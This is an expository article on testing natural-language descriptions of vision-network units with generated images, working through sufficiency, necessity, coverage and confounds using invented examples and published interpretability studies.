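# Sufficiency, necessity and specificity tests of vision unit explanations with synthetic stimuli

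## What a unit description claims and how generated images test it

A vision network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. Engineers train the network on a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle should represent. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, try to work this out afterwards. They often pick one small part of the network, find the images that give it a high value, and attach a short description such as "dog". Software can now write these descriptions and help test them. In a test, an image generator produces pictures of what the description names, and the researcher checks whether that part of the network responds. But a strong response to pictures of dogs doesn't establish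 that the part detects dogs, because a fur detector would probably respond strongly too.

### Units and activations

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per image, and that number is its activation. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, write a unit as a function f that maps an image x to a real number f(x). They write a concept as a function c, where c(x) is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't.

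A single neuron fits this definition directly. A channel of a convolutional network needs one extra step, because it applies the same small filter at every position in the image and so produces a map of values. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes the mean of the map. The features of a sparse autoencoder also count as units. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to re-express a layer's values as a list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given image.

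Activations have no natural scale, so researchers often call a unit active on an image when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the top 1% of the unit's activations over a reference set of photographs. A looser threshold would change every percentage that depends on it.

### Where descriptions come from

Most methods for describing a unit start by running a large set of photographs through the network, recording the unit's activation on each, and looking for what the images with the highest activations have in common. The methods differ mainly in who or what makes that comparison.

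CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It scores every photograph against every entry in a word list, such as the 20,000 most common English words, and picks the entry whose scores best match the unit's activations. MILAN (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022) takes the 15 images that activate the unit most and captions them with a model trained on human descriptions of such sets. INVERT (Bykov and colleagues) needs labelled photographs. It searches logical combinations of the labels, such as "dog" OR "llama", for the one whose images the unit's activation best separates from the rest.

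Newer methods use generated images while writing the description. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) use a language model to reduce captions of the top images to five candidate descriptions, then generate ten images for each and choose a candidate based on the unit's responses. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) repeatedly have a language model propose a concept, generate images of it, and use the unit's mean activation as a score to guide the next proposal.

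A description based on a unit's top images can miss part of what the unit does. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that these images don't completely characterise a unit, and they show one that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, point out that the top images show only the extreme tail of a unit's behaviour. Human evaluations usually have the same weakness because raters see the same images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead designed their rating study to estimate how well a description fits the activations across all inputs.

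A hypothetical unit might respond to any furry animal, such as a dog, cat, rabbit or bear. If the photographs contain more dogs than other furry animals, or the dogs happen to fill more of the frame, the 15 top images could all be dogs. A method that works from those images would then very likely label the unit "dog". Ji and colleagues examined a similar unit in a real network, the image classifier ViT-B/16. Older methods gave it coarse labels such as "Dog", while their own method gave "Short Dense Coat".

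### What the description commits its author to

Anyone who labels a unit "dog" is making a claim about the function from image to activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the goal of a description as a human-readable approximation of that function, one that lets the reader tell which images activate the unit strongly and which don't. It is easy to forget that someone who chooses "dog" rather than "furry animal" is also predicting that the unit won't activate strongly on cats.

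None of this concerns the unit's effect on the network's output. That effect is a different function, which maps the unit's activation to the output, and studying it requires changing the activation and measuring how the output changes. Ji and colleagues disabled a unit in the classifier ResNet-50 that responds mostly to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mainly on feline categories. The fur unit could respond to every furry animal and still have no effect on the output because later layers don't use its activation, and no amount of testing with pictures of dogs would reveal that.

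A word for the relation that "dog" is supposed to describe will be useful. A unit *tracks* a concept when two things hold:

- Across images, its activation varies with the presence of the concept: f(x) tends to be higher where c(x) = 1 than where c(x) = 0.
- The activation also varies with the concept when everything else in the image stays the same: if x and x′ differ only in that x contains the concept, f(x) is higher than f(x′).

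Both conditions are needed. A unit that responds to lawns would satisfy the first for "dog" in any collection where people photograph their dogs on grass. It fails the second because erasing the dog and keeping the lawn would not change its activation. The second isn't enough alone either, since adding a dog might raise the activation slightly in every matched pair while the background accounts for nearly all the variation between images.

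A test that removes a concept from an image should keep everything else fixed, and deciding what counts as "everything else" takes some care. Zaigrajew and colleagues test their descriptions partly by having an image-editing model remove the concept and measuring how far the activation drops. If a unit that responds to fur is described as "dog", removing the dog also removes the fur, so the activation drops and the result appears to support the description. But some dog breeds are hairless, so fur isn't part of what makes something a dog and should have stayed fixed. A fairer edit would replace the dog with a cat that has a similar coat, which would hardly change the unit's activation.

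### The three-step test

In its generic form, the test with generated images goes like this:

1. Give the description to a text-to-image generator as a prompt and produce a set of concept images.
2. Run the concept images through the network and record the unit's activation on each. Do the same with a set of control images.
3. Compare the two sets of activations and turn the difference into a score.

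Kopf and colleagues gave the test this form in CoSy, with ordinary photographs from the network's validation data as controls. Studies usually generate few images. Zaigrajew and colleagues used five per concept, and Kopf and colleagues used 50 per class in their checks. For the score, some researchers count how often the unit is active, while others use the AUC (the chance that a concept image activates the unit more than a control does) or a difference in mean activation.

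Labelled photographs of dogs are plentiful, so the description "dog" can be tested without a generator, but photographs matching a free-text description can be hard to find. Ji and colleagues drew two such descriptions for one ResNet-18 unit, "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat", from its top images, the ones that activated it most. Generating images to test them took only two prompts. The unit was active on 98% of the generated images of curly coats and 26% of those of beards, so the beards were probably just something the top images had in common.

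That example also shows a second reason to generate new images, which is that they may separate concepts that happened to appear together in the original photographs. Bai and colleagues generate images partly for this reason. New images won't always separate the concepts, because image generators also learn from photographs. For example, a generator prompted for a dog will nearly always include fur.

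The test also assumes that a network responds to a generated dog much as it would to a photographed one. In 2024 Kopf and colleagues checked this on four image classifiers, using 50 output classes for each. The output unit for a class responded slightly more to generated images than to real ones, but the two sets of responses overlapped heavily. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports a gap in the other direction for hidden layers, where the real image activated more neurons than its generated counterpart in 68.1% of pairs when generation was structure-guided. It also reports that generated images strongly activate fewer of the neurons that respond strongly to real images, but selecting neurons by their response to real images biases this comparison in favour of real images.

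The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, since an output unit trained to recognise a class could be more forgiving than the layers below it. But descriptions mostly concern hidden units, so the newer result matters more here. It means that a weak response to generated images has two possible causes: the description may be wrong, or the images may be poor stand-ins. The second risk grows when the network's own images look unlike anything a generator usually draws. Ji and colleagues tried a network trained on satellite pictures, and the share of generated images that activated the units fell to 75%, from 84% for a network trained on everyday scenes. (Some of that fall may come from worse descriptions, as the authors acknowledge.)

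### Counting the four cases

Once a threshold is set, every image falls into one of four cells, according to whether it contains the concept and whether the unit is active. In an example with invented numbers, the fur unit is described as "dog" and tested on 10,000 photographs, of which 200 show dogs, 300 show other furry animals and 9,500 show neither. The threshold is set at the top 5% of activations.

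| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Dog absent | 320 | 9,480 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 320 images in the lower left cell, 270 show other furry animals and 50 show something else, perhaps a fluffy rug.

The table gives three rates. The response rate, P(active | concept), is the share of dog images on which the unit is active (180 out of 200, or 90%). The false-alarm rate, P(active | no concept), is the share of images without a dog on which the unit is active (320 out of 9,800, or about 3.3%). Coverage, P(concept | active), is the share of the unit's active images that contain a dog (180 out of 500, or 36%).

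Someone who saw only the first two rates would think "dog" an excellent description. The coverage shows that nearly two thirds of the images that activate the unit have no dog in them. Both impressions come from the same 10,000 images, and the reason they differ is that dogs are rare. If p is the share of all images that contain the concept, then

coverage = (response rate × p) / (response rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)).

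With p at 2%, a false-alarm rate of 3.3% produces more false alarms than there are dog images. If dogs had appeared in half the images, with both rates unchanged, coverage would have been 96.5%.

This matters for the three-step test because the tester chooses how many concept images to generate and how many controls to use. The generated images give the response rate, and the controls give a false-alarm rate, provided they lack the concept. Coverage computed from the pooled sets would depend on the ratio the tester chose, so it has to be estimated from images in their natural proportions.

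### Precision and recall trade places

Instead of these names, most papers use "precision" and "recall", which come from the study of classifiers. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that are predicted. Both terms depend on what counts as the prediction and what counts as the truth, and Oikarinen and colleagues show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that papers choose differently. Some treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will be active, while others treat the unit as a classifier that predicts whether the concept is present.

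| | Description predicts the unit | Unit predicts the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate, P(active given concept) | precision | recall |
| Coverage, P(concept given active) | recall | precision |
| False-alarm rate, P(active given no concept) | false omission rate | false positive rate |

Oikarinen and colleagues use the names in the middle column. In their made-up example, a "pets" unit is tested on six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and is active on the dogs and the cat. The description "dog" gets a precision of 1, since the unit is active on both dogs, and a recall of 0.67, since two of the three active images show a dog. A researcher who treats the unit as the classifier would report the same result as a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67. In 2015, Zhou and co-workers had people judge the top images of units and called the resulting score precision, but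 Oikarinen and colleagues list it under recall. Precision and recall figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking each paper's formula.

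## Sufficiency: what strong responses to concept images show

A tester needs only concept images and a threshold to measure the response rate. The rate measures sufficiency, which means that the presence of the concept is enough to activate the unit.

### Strict and graded sufficiency

A concept is strictly sufficient for a unit if f(x) exceeds the threshold for every image x with c(x) = 1. One clear picture of a dog that leaves the unit inactive is therefore enough to show that "dog" isn't strictly sufficient. For example, "dog" isn't strictly sufficient for the fur unit, because some dogs are hairless.

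The graded form of sufficiency requires only a high response rate, P(active | concept), and researchers have no agreed standard for "high". *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* accepts a label if at least 80% of the images of the concept activate the neuron and a statistical test shows that the neuron activates more strongly on them than on other images.

A response rate applies to a particular population of images, which in the three-step test is the images the generator draws for the prompt. Testing more images gives a more precise estimate of that rate. If all 50 images from a prompt activate the unit, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate for that prompt is at least 94%. With only five images, the number Zaigrajew and colleagues used, a perfect result puts the lower limit at 55%.

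When a test searches over versions of each image, a strong response shows only that some arrangement of the concept activates the unit. This is a weaker claim than that the unit responds to a high proportion of the concept images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses such a search to test computer models of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. It rotates and otherwise transforms each generated image, then keeps the version with the highest predicted response. The search is justified because many of these neurons respond only to edges at a particular angle, and the generator can't control that angle.

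Neither form of sufficiency describes how a unit responds to images that lack the concept. If a unit were active on every possible image, every concept would be strictly sufficient for it.

### From a strong response to a description

The usual argument from a generated-image test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The generated images show the concept.
2. The unit responds strongly to them.
3. Therefore the unit tracks the concept.

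The first premise can fail. Kopf and colleagues found that MILAN often produces descriptions that a generator can hardly depict, such as "white areas" or "nothing". The second premise is a measurement and is usually the safest part of the argument.

The conclusion doesn't follow even when both premises are true. Ji and colleagues correctly state that if a concept reflects what the unit does, images of the concept should activate it. But they also describe the 98% response of their ResNet-18 unit to curly coats as "confirming the correctness of the concept", which reverses the conditional. This is like diagnosing measles from a fever alone because measles causes fever. The argument needs a third premise, that nothing else in the images would have produced the same response.

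### Rival descriptions that predict the same result

Suppose the fur unit is active on 48 of 50 generated pictures of dogs (an invented result). At least five other kinds of description would predict a similar result.

The unit may track a broader concept, such as furry animals. Descriptions written from top images do tend to be too narrow. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that two recent description methods built on language models did no better than simpler ones. They attribute this partly to the methods' focus on highly activating images, which makes the descriptions too specific. Even the best descriptions in their study had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the units' activations.

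The unit may instead track a part or a texture. In 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* introduced a way to map what a whole layer represents by generating pictures that correspond to averaged activations. In the *activation atlas* for the classifier InceptionV1, one region that resembles a collection of animal heads consists mostly of eyes, fur and noses that could belong to any mammal, with only some differences between kinds of animal. That finding concerns averages over many units, but in 2026 Ji and colleagues reported a similar case for a single unit in ViT-B/16. Other methods described the unit as "Brush", while theirs gave "Bristles of Various Colors". Pictures of brushes would activate the unit if either description were correct.

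The unit could also be responding to something that usually appears with dogs, such as a lawn or a lead. The generator often includes such things even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Partly for this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many real units have a single correct description. The unit from the MILAN study that responds to dog faces and cupcakes would respond strongly to generated dog faces. The test would then support "dog face", a correct but incomplete description, without revealing the response to cupcakes.

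Finally, the unit may be active on nearly everything. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* describes a neuron labelled "skyscraper" that comes close. It was active on 80% of the skyscraper images, which meets the paper's standard for a response rate, but also on about 70% of the other images. A tester who looked only at the response rate would have accepted the label, but the statistical test caught the problem.

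### How much a strong response counts

These rivals don't make a strong response worthless. To see what it is worth, compare how probable each hypothesis made the result. For two hypotheses H1 and H2, the likelihood ratio is

P(result | H1) / P(result | H2),

and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of H1 over H2 before the test by this ratio to give the odds afterwards. If both hypotheses made the result equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't move.

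Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the unit tracks dogs, a 20% chance that it tracks furry animals, and a 70% chance that it tracks something unrelated to either. A generated dog picture has a 95% chance of activating the unit under each of the first two hypotheses and a 1% chance under the third. The researcher then generates dog pictures one at a time, and each one activates the unit.

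| Hypothesis | Before the test | After one picture | After two pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 10% | 33% | 33% |
| Furry animals | 20% | 65% | 67% |
| Something unrelated | 70% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The first picture more than triples the probability of "dog", so the test provides some evidence for the description. But the picture raises the probability of "furry animal" by the same factor. After two pictures, the unrelated hypotheses have almost no probability left, and "dog" stays at one third however many more ordinary dog pictures the researcher generates.

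The starting probabilities therefore matter, and for single neurons they should probably favour an explanation messier than a one-word concept. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) cites earlier findings that only a small fraction of individual neurons are highly selective for a concept. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find more selective units, so researchers studying their features can reasonably start with more confidence in a one-word explanation.

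The ratio moves away from 1 only on images for which the hypotheses predict different responses. Suppose one of the 50 pictures shows a hairless dog and leaves the unit inactive. If the unit had a 95% chance of activating under "dog" and a 5% chance under "furry animal", the miss favours "furry animal" by 19 to 1 (these numbers are invented too). So the two misses in the earlier result of 48 out of 50 could be more informative than all the hits, and reporting only "96%" leaves that information out.

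### CoSy's check on output units

Kopf and colleagues base CoSy on a sufficiency assumption, that a good description names an input that strongly activates the unit. For the three-step test, they generate 50 images per description with Stable Diffusion XL and, as in CLIP-Dissect, average each channel's activation map. CoSy is still in use, and Zaigrajew and colleagues describe it as a benchmark in their 2026 paper.

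To check their scores, Kopf and colleagues returned to the output units of their four image classifiers, where the right description is known. They scored each unit with its true class name, then with the name of a randomly chosen class. The average AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for true names and 0.44 to 0.49 for random names, where 0.5 is chance. When they repeated the check with the target class left out, the random names scored 0.49 to 0.52.

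This is good evidence that CoSy can separate a true description from an arbitrary one. It is much weaker evidence about near misses, because a random class is rarely similar to the right one. For the output unit that detects coffee mugs, a random name might be "submarine", while the useful comparison would be "cup". Scores for random names vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.24, so some wrong names must score well above chance. These are plausibly the names closest to the truth, but the published averages don't show whether they are.

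Output units are also an easy case. Training pushes each one to respond only to its own class, so it is less likely than a hidden unit to respond to a broader concept or to something unrelated. For example, training penalises a classifier's "Labrador" unit for responding to other dogs, but it doesn't directly penalise a hidden unit for responding to every kind of fur.

The choice of prompt can also favour a rival explanation. Kopf and colleagues tried five wordings and chose "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept, because it produced the images most similar to ImageNet photographs. But fur takes up much of the picture in a close-up of a dog. The images were also more alike than those from the plainer "photo of", with an average similarity of 0.89 against 0.84, where 1 means identical. Fifty close-ups therefore cover less of the variety among dogs than one might expect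 from that many images.

Kopf and colleagues recognise that a concept's breadth is a separate question. They generated 50 images for each of two ImageNet classes, "ladybug" and "pug", and 50 for every broader term above them, up to "entity". Broader terms didn't reliably produce more varied images. Two starting classes are few, but the result suggests that a test of "furry animal" could use a rather narrow set of animals. It might then closely resemble the test of "dog", even though the two descriptions imply different predictions.

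### SIEVE's activation rate

Ji and colleagues call their method SIEVE, and it uses the response rate in a purer form than CoSy does. The method first keeps only units with a marked preference, which it measures by dividing the 99th percentile of the unit's activations by the median. It then takes the 20 top images, crops them to the region where the unit is most active, sorts the crops into clusters, and uses CLIP to propose two concepts for each cluster. A generator draws images of each concept, and the activation rate is

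activation rate = (number of generated images with f(x) > T) / (number of generated images),

where T is the unit's top-1% threshold from the reference photographs.

This threshold provides some protection against units that are active on nearly everything, because it limits the unit to being active on about 1% of the reference photographs. The unit could still respond to a feature that generated images share, and the activation rate on one concept's images alone wouldn't reveal that.

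The ResNet-18 unit's 26% rate for beards is well below its 98% rate for curly coats, but it is 26 times the 1% rate for the reference photographs. Some of the generated beards may have looked enough like a curly coat to activate the unit. The two rates favour the coat over the beard as an explanation, but they don't show whether the unit responds to curly coats specifically, to curly hair in general, or to a woolly texture that isn't hair.

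For ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86.29% for SIEVE, against 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of common words. However, SIEVE uses the same activation rate to filter its concepts and to score them. It computes the mean rate, discards every candidate below it, and recomputes the mean from the rest.

A filter like this raises the mean whenever the candidates' rates differ. If four candidates had rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% (invented numbers), the mean would be 60%. Discarding the last two would raise it to 85% without improving any description. Because the cutoff is the average, mediocre candidates can pass if the rest are worse, and some candidates fail even if they are all excellent.

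Without the verification step, which filters out weak descriptions, SIEVE's mean rate is 72.87%, so filtering accounts for 13.4 points of its 28.4-percentage-point lead over CLIP-Dissect. The paper treats the filter as part of SIEVE, so the other methods' averages presumably still include their weak descriptions. A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to every method and then score the remaining descriptions on new images.

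The verification filter may still be useful. When Ji and colleagues compared descriptions of output units with the true class names, adding the filter improved the match from 0.766 to 0.791 on one similarity scale. The gain is small, but it can't come just from selecting on the activation rate, because this comparison doesn't use that rate.

Ji and colleagues also present their test as an intervention. They describe generating new images as a constructive alternative to disabling a unit, which they call destructive. Generating images is an intervention in the sense that the tester chooses what to show the network and no longer depends on the content of the reference photographs. But it changes the whole image, so a new picture of a curly coat also brings a new animal, background, pose and lighting, any of which could contribute to the response. To intervene on the concept itself, the tester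 would have to add or remove it while keeping the rest of the picture the same, as the second condition for tracking requires.

### When the description names the bird and the unit responds to the branch

There is evidence for the rival explanation involving accompanying content. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse autoencoder features in the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, two models that take images and answer in text. Each model described its own features under different methods. In one, the model was given the five images that activated the feature most. In another, called steering, the researchers gave the model a blank white image, added the feature to the encoder's internal values, and asked the model to describe the image.

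For one feature, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, tangled branches with small dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues call this kind of error contextual bias. The description names a prominent object that recurs in the top images, but the feature responds to what surrounds that object.

To see how often this happens, they examined the 300 features whose two descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active region of the image, and had Gemma 3 sort the descriptions into "background", "animal" and "other". When the top images had a heatmap over the active region, 125 features had a background description from steering but an animal description from the images. The table gives this count for both models, but lists the share as 47.7% for Gemma 3 and 41.7% for InternVL3. With 300 features,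 41.7% is correct. A share of 47.7% would require 143 features or a total of 262, and every other entry in the table fits a total of 300. The Gemma 3 entry therefore probably has a mistake in either the count or the percentage, and the true share could be 42% or 48%.

Neither number measures how common the bias is among features in general, because the researchers chose the 300 for their large disagreements. Steering is also an imperfect reference. The largest Gemma 3 model generated a description of a bird in flight when Ferrando and colleagues gave it a blank image and added no feature.

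In a second, more convincing version of the experiment, the researchers masked everything outside the active region. Animal descriptions then replaced background ones for only 23 features in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. If the features had responded to the animals, the animals should have remained visible and the descriptions should have kept naming them. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) also masks images according to where a unit is active, so that other content doesn't distort the description.

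A generated-image test could easily miss this error. Pictures of a bird perched on a branch contain branches, so a branch feature would respond to them and the bird description would pass. Ferrando and colleagues report averages consistent with this. In Gemma 3, descriptions from heatmaps had a higher AUC on generated images than descriptions from masked images (0.791 against 0.723), but they matched the active region slightly less well (0.198 against 0.211, where 1 would be a perfect overlap). InternVL3 shows the same pattern. These averages include many features without contextual bias, so the bias may not be the cause. They still show that one description method can score higher than another on a sufficiency test but be worse at naming the right part of the image.

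### What a weak response rules out

A sufficiency test is better at rejecting descriptions than at confirming them. If a description implies that pictures of wheels strongly activate the fur unit, but clear pictures of wheels leave it inactive, the description is wrong, regardless of how it compares with other descriptions.

Generated images can make this test unfairly strict, however, because hidden units can respond less to them than to photographs. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* examined neurons whose label matched an object in a photograph, and compared their activation on the photograph with their activation on an image generated from a list of the same objects. The photograph produced the higher activation in 65.7% of the comparisons. A description that narrowly misses a strict threshold may therefore be worth retesting with photographs.

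Generated images that the unit does respond to also help testers interpret a low rate. The ResNet-18 unit's 98% rate for curly coats shows that it can respond strongly to generated pictures, so its low rate for beards is unlikely to come from a general problem with generated images. The tester still needs to look at the beard pictures, in case the generator drew beards badly.

A few fair pictures can be enough to reject a wrong description. Suppose each wheel picture has a 95% chance of activating the unit if "wheel" is the right description, but a 1% chance if "furry animal" is (these numbers are also invented). Each picture that leaves the unit inactive then favours "furry animal" by about 20 to 1, and two of them favour it by nearly 400 to 1. The test is therefore a quick way to discard most of a long list of candidates before working on the few that are hard to tell apart.

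## Necessity: whether the unit needs the concept in order to respond

A concept is necessary for a unit if the unit is active only when the concept is present. A sufficiency test can't establish this, because every picture in it contains the concept. For the fur unit, "dog" isn't necessary, since a cat also activates it. "Necessary" has two senses here, and a description can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

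### Two senses of necessity

In the population sense, a concept is strictly necessary if c(x) = 1 for every image x in the population on which the unit is active. A single image that activates the unit without containing the concept refutes the claim. Necessity can also be measured by degree as coverage, P(concept | active), which was 36% for the fur unit described as "dog" in the earlier example.

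The intervention sense of necessity compares an image with an edited copy. Suppose x contains a dog and activates the unit, and x⁻ is the same image without the dog. The dog was strictly necessary for that response if f(x⁻) is at or below the threshold. In the graded form, f(x⁻) only has to be lower than f(x). This is the second condition for tracking, applied to images that already activate the unit.

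For a unit that detects dog leads, "dog" can be almost strictly necessary in the population sense but not necessary at all in the intervention sense. Nearly every photo of a dog lead also shows a dog, so the coverage of "dog" could be close to 100%. But erasing only the dog would not change the activation, as with the earlier lawn unit.

The opposite happens with a unit that responds to dogs or cars. Removing the dog from a photograph that has no car makes the unit inactive, but the coverage of "dog" is low if most of the photographs that activate the unit show cars.

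The example of the lead depends on the collection having few photographs of a lead by itself. If the population contained every possible image, including edited ones, any concept strictly necessary in the population sense would also be necessary in the intervention sense. Real collections are much smaller, so a tester needs to check for both kinds of necessity.

### Why generated images can't measure coverage

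Coverage is the share of a unit's activating images that contain the concept, so measuring it requires a sample of those images. A generator prompted with "dog" produces a sample of dog images instead. If it works properly, all 50 of its pictures contain a dog, including any that activate the unit. Coverage within that set is therefore 100% for any unit that responds to at least one picture, even if other things also activate it. Adding control images doesn't fix this, because coverage then depends on the ratio of dog images to control images, which the tester chooses.

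Coverage is fairly easy to estimate with photographs. The tester runs a large collection through the network, keeps the images on which the unit is active, draws a random sample, and has a person or a vision-language model check each one for the concept. The inactive images don't need labels. If 36 out of 100 sampled images show a dog, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 46%, which is precise enough to reject "dog" as a full description. The photographs should be different from the ones that produced the description, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend for evaluations in general.

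High coverage doesn't show that a description is right either, because a broad enough description covers every active image. Coverage is therefore only informative alongside a response rate. In Oikarinen and colleagues' made-up example of a "pets" unit, "animal" has a coverage of 1, the same as "pet", although the unit is active on only half of the animals. In the earlier table for the fur unit, "furry animal" covers 90% of the active images, and "animal" covers at least as many.

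### A unit that responds to dogs or cars

Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs contains 200 dogs and 600 cars, and no photograph shows both. The unit is active on 95% of the dog photographs (190), 95% of the car photographs (570), and no others.

The description "dog" would pass any sufficiency test, because the response rate is 95% and dog pictures would activate the unit more than nearly all ordinary photographs. But the coverage is only 25%, and a tester who generated more dog pictures would still learn nothing about the cars.

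In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas searched for combinations of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched the image regions where a unit was active. They scored each combination by intersection over union, which is the area where the unit is active and the combination applies, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. A combination therefore scores lower if it misses part of the area where the unit is active.

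For one unit in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the best single label was "bullring". Longer combinations of labels raised the score from 0.05 to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Generated pictures of bullrings would probably have activated the unit and so supported the label "bullring", which misses most of what the unit responds to.

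Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts, such as "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". But the different objects in a unit's description can share a feature that the unit detects. Mu and Andreas concluded that a unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which had no label in their dataset.

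Low coverage can therefore mean that the unit also responds to a second concept, or that the description names only one instance of a broader concept. The dog-or-car unit needs a second concept added to its description, while the fur unit needs its description broadened.

The 31% figure comes from one layer of one network, but newer methods still have trouble with units that have several triggers. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may find one trigger and miss the others. They suggest repeating the search with instructions to avoid concepts already found. This could reveal that cars activate the dog-or-car unit, but someone would still have to examine the photographs that activate the unit to learn that three quarters of them show cars.

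### Sampling the whole range of activations

Oikarinen and colleagues show that measuring coverage on the images that activate a unit most gives the coverage only at a very high threshold, and the result may not hold at lower activations.

For example, dogs might activate the dog-or-car unit more strongly than cars do. The 760 active images could then divide as follows (again with invented numbers):

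| Activation | Active images | Images with a dog | Share with a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Medium | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Weak | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Total | 760 | 190 | 25% |

Someone who looked at the top 15 or even the top 60 images would see only dogs. Coverage would be 100% if the threshold included only the strong group, 62% if it also included the medium group, and 25% if it included all active images. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports the threshold.

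To cover the whole range, the tester can split it into intervals, label a random sample from each, and weight the results:

coverage = sum over intervals of (share of active images in the interval × share of its labelled images that contain the concept).

Suppose the tester labels 50 images from each group and finds 50, 25 and 3 dogs. Pooling them gives 78 out of 150, or 52%, which is too high because the strong images make up a third of the sample but only 8% of the active images. Weighting each group by its share of the active images gives an estimate of 25%. Sampling by group also ensures that rare, strong activations are well represented, whereas a simple random sample of 50 active images would include only about four of them.

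Some researchers instead combine top images with random ones. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores from this *top-and-random* sampling fail basic sanity checks. One likely problem is that random images seldom activate a selective unit, so the sample has very few images with moderate activations, and the car images would be among those.

Correlation over a whole collection avoids choosing a sample or a threshold. In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to predict each unit's activations from its description. For LINE's descriptions, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged only about 0.05 across the networks they tested, although the descriptions had an average AUC of 0.95 on generated images. Low coverage, mistakes by SigLIP, or weak responses to some images of the concept could each explain part of that gap.

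### The curve-detector study

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) already used sampling by activation level to study a unit in InceptionV1 that appears to respond to curves at a particular orientation. Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so a description based on those images might well have been "clock".

The researchers divided the unit's activations into intervals and drew the same number of images from each. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing their activations, into four groups: curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images with no curve. Activations differed fairly clearly between the groups. When the unit responded strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve.

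The weaker activations were less clear. The unit was active in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it were in neither of the first two groups. Cammarata and colleagues didn't publish a precision-recall curve, partly because labelling errors among the many weak responses would have dominated it.

They instead weighted each image by its activation. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. This measure resembles coverage but gives strong responses more influence. If the strong, medium and weak groups in the dog-or-car example had average activations of 8, 3 and 1, dogs would account for 51% of the total activation, although they make up only 25% of the active images.

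Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activated the unit. As evidence, they made pictures of the features in the previous layer that had driven each response, and these often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. Such misses are plausible, since Cammarata reported that hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. But the previous layer also has curve detectors, so a picture built from its features could show a curve where a person wouldn't see one in the photograph.

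The study's drawn images give stronger evidence. The researchers drew simple curves with varying orientation and curvature, which activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. They also drew angles and a series of shapes that gradually changed from an angle into a smooth curve, and the unit's strongest activation increased as the shapes became rounder.

Straightening a drawn curve is an unusually clean intervention because it leaves almost everything else in the drawing the same. The unit's activation drops as the curve disappears, but not always to zero, because a straight edge with the right orientation still partly activates it. A curve may therefore be necessary for a strong response but not for a weak one.

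### Removing the concept from a photograph

Nobody can draw a dog from two parameters, so testers who want to remove one have to edit photographs. The reasoning behind a removal test goes like this:

1. The photograph contains a dog and activates the unit.
2. The edited copy differs only in that the dog is gone.
3. The activation is lower on the edited copy.
4. Therefore the dog contributed to the response.

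The conclusion holds for that photograph if the first three statements are true, but the second is usually false. Along with the dog's fur, the edit may remove its shadow and lead, and the editing model has to generate a background where the dog was. Any of these changes could lower the activation.

The choice of photographs can make the problem worse. Testers often start with images that activate the unit very strongly, so the activation has much more room to fall than to rise, and almost any edit might lower it. A simple check is to remove something else of about the same size, such as a cushion, and see whether the activation falls as far.

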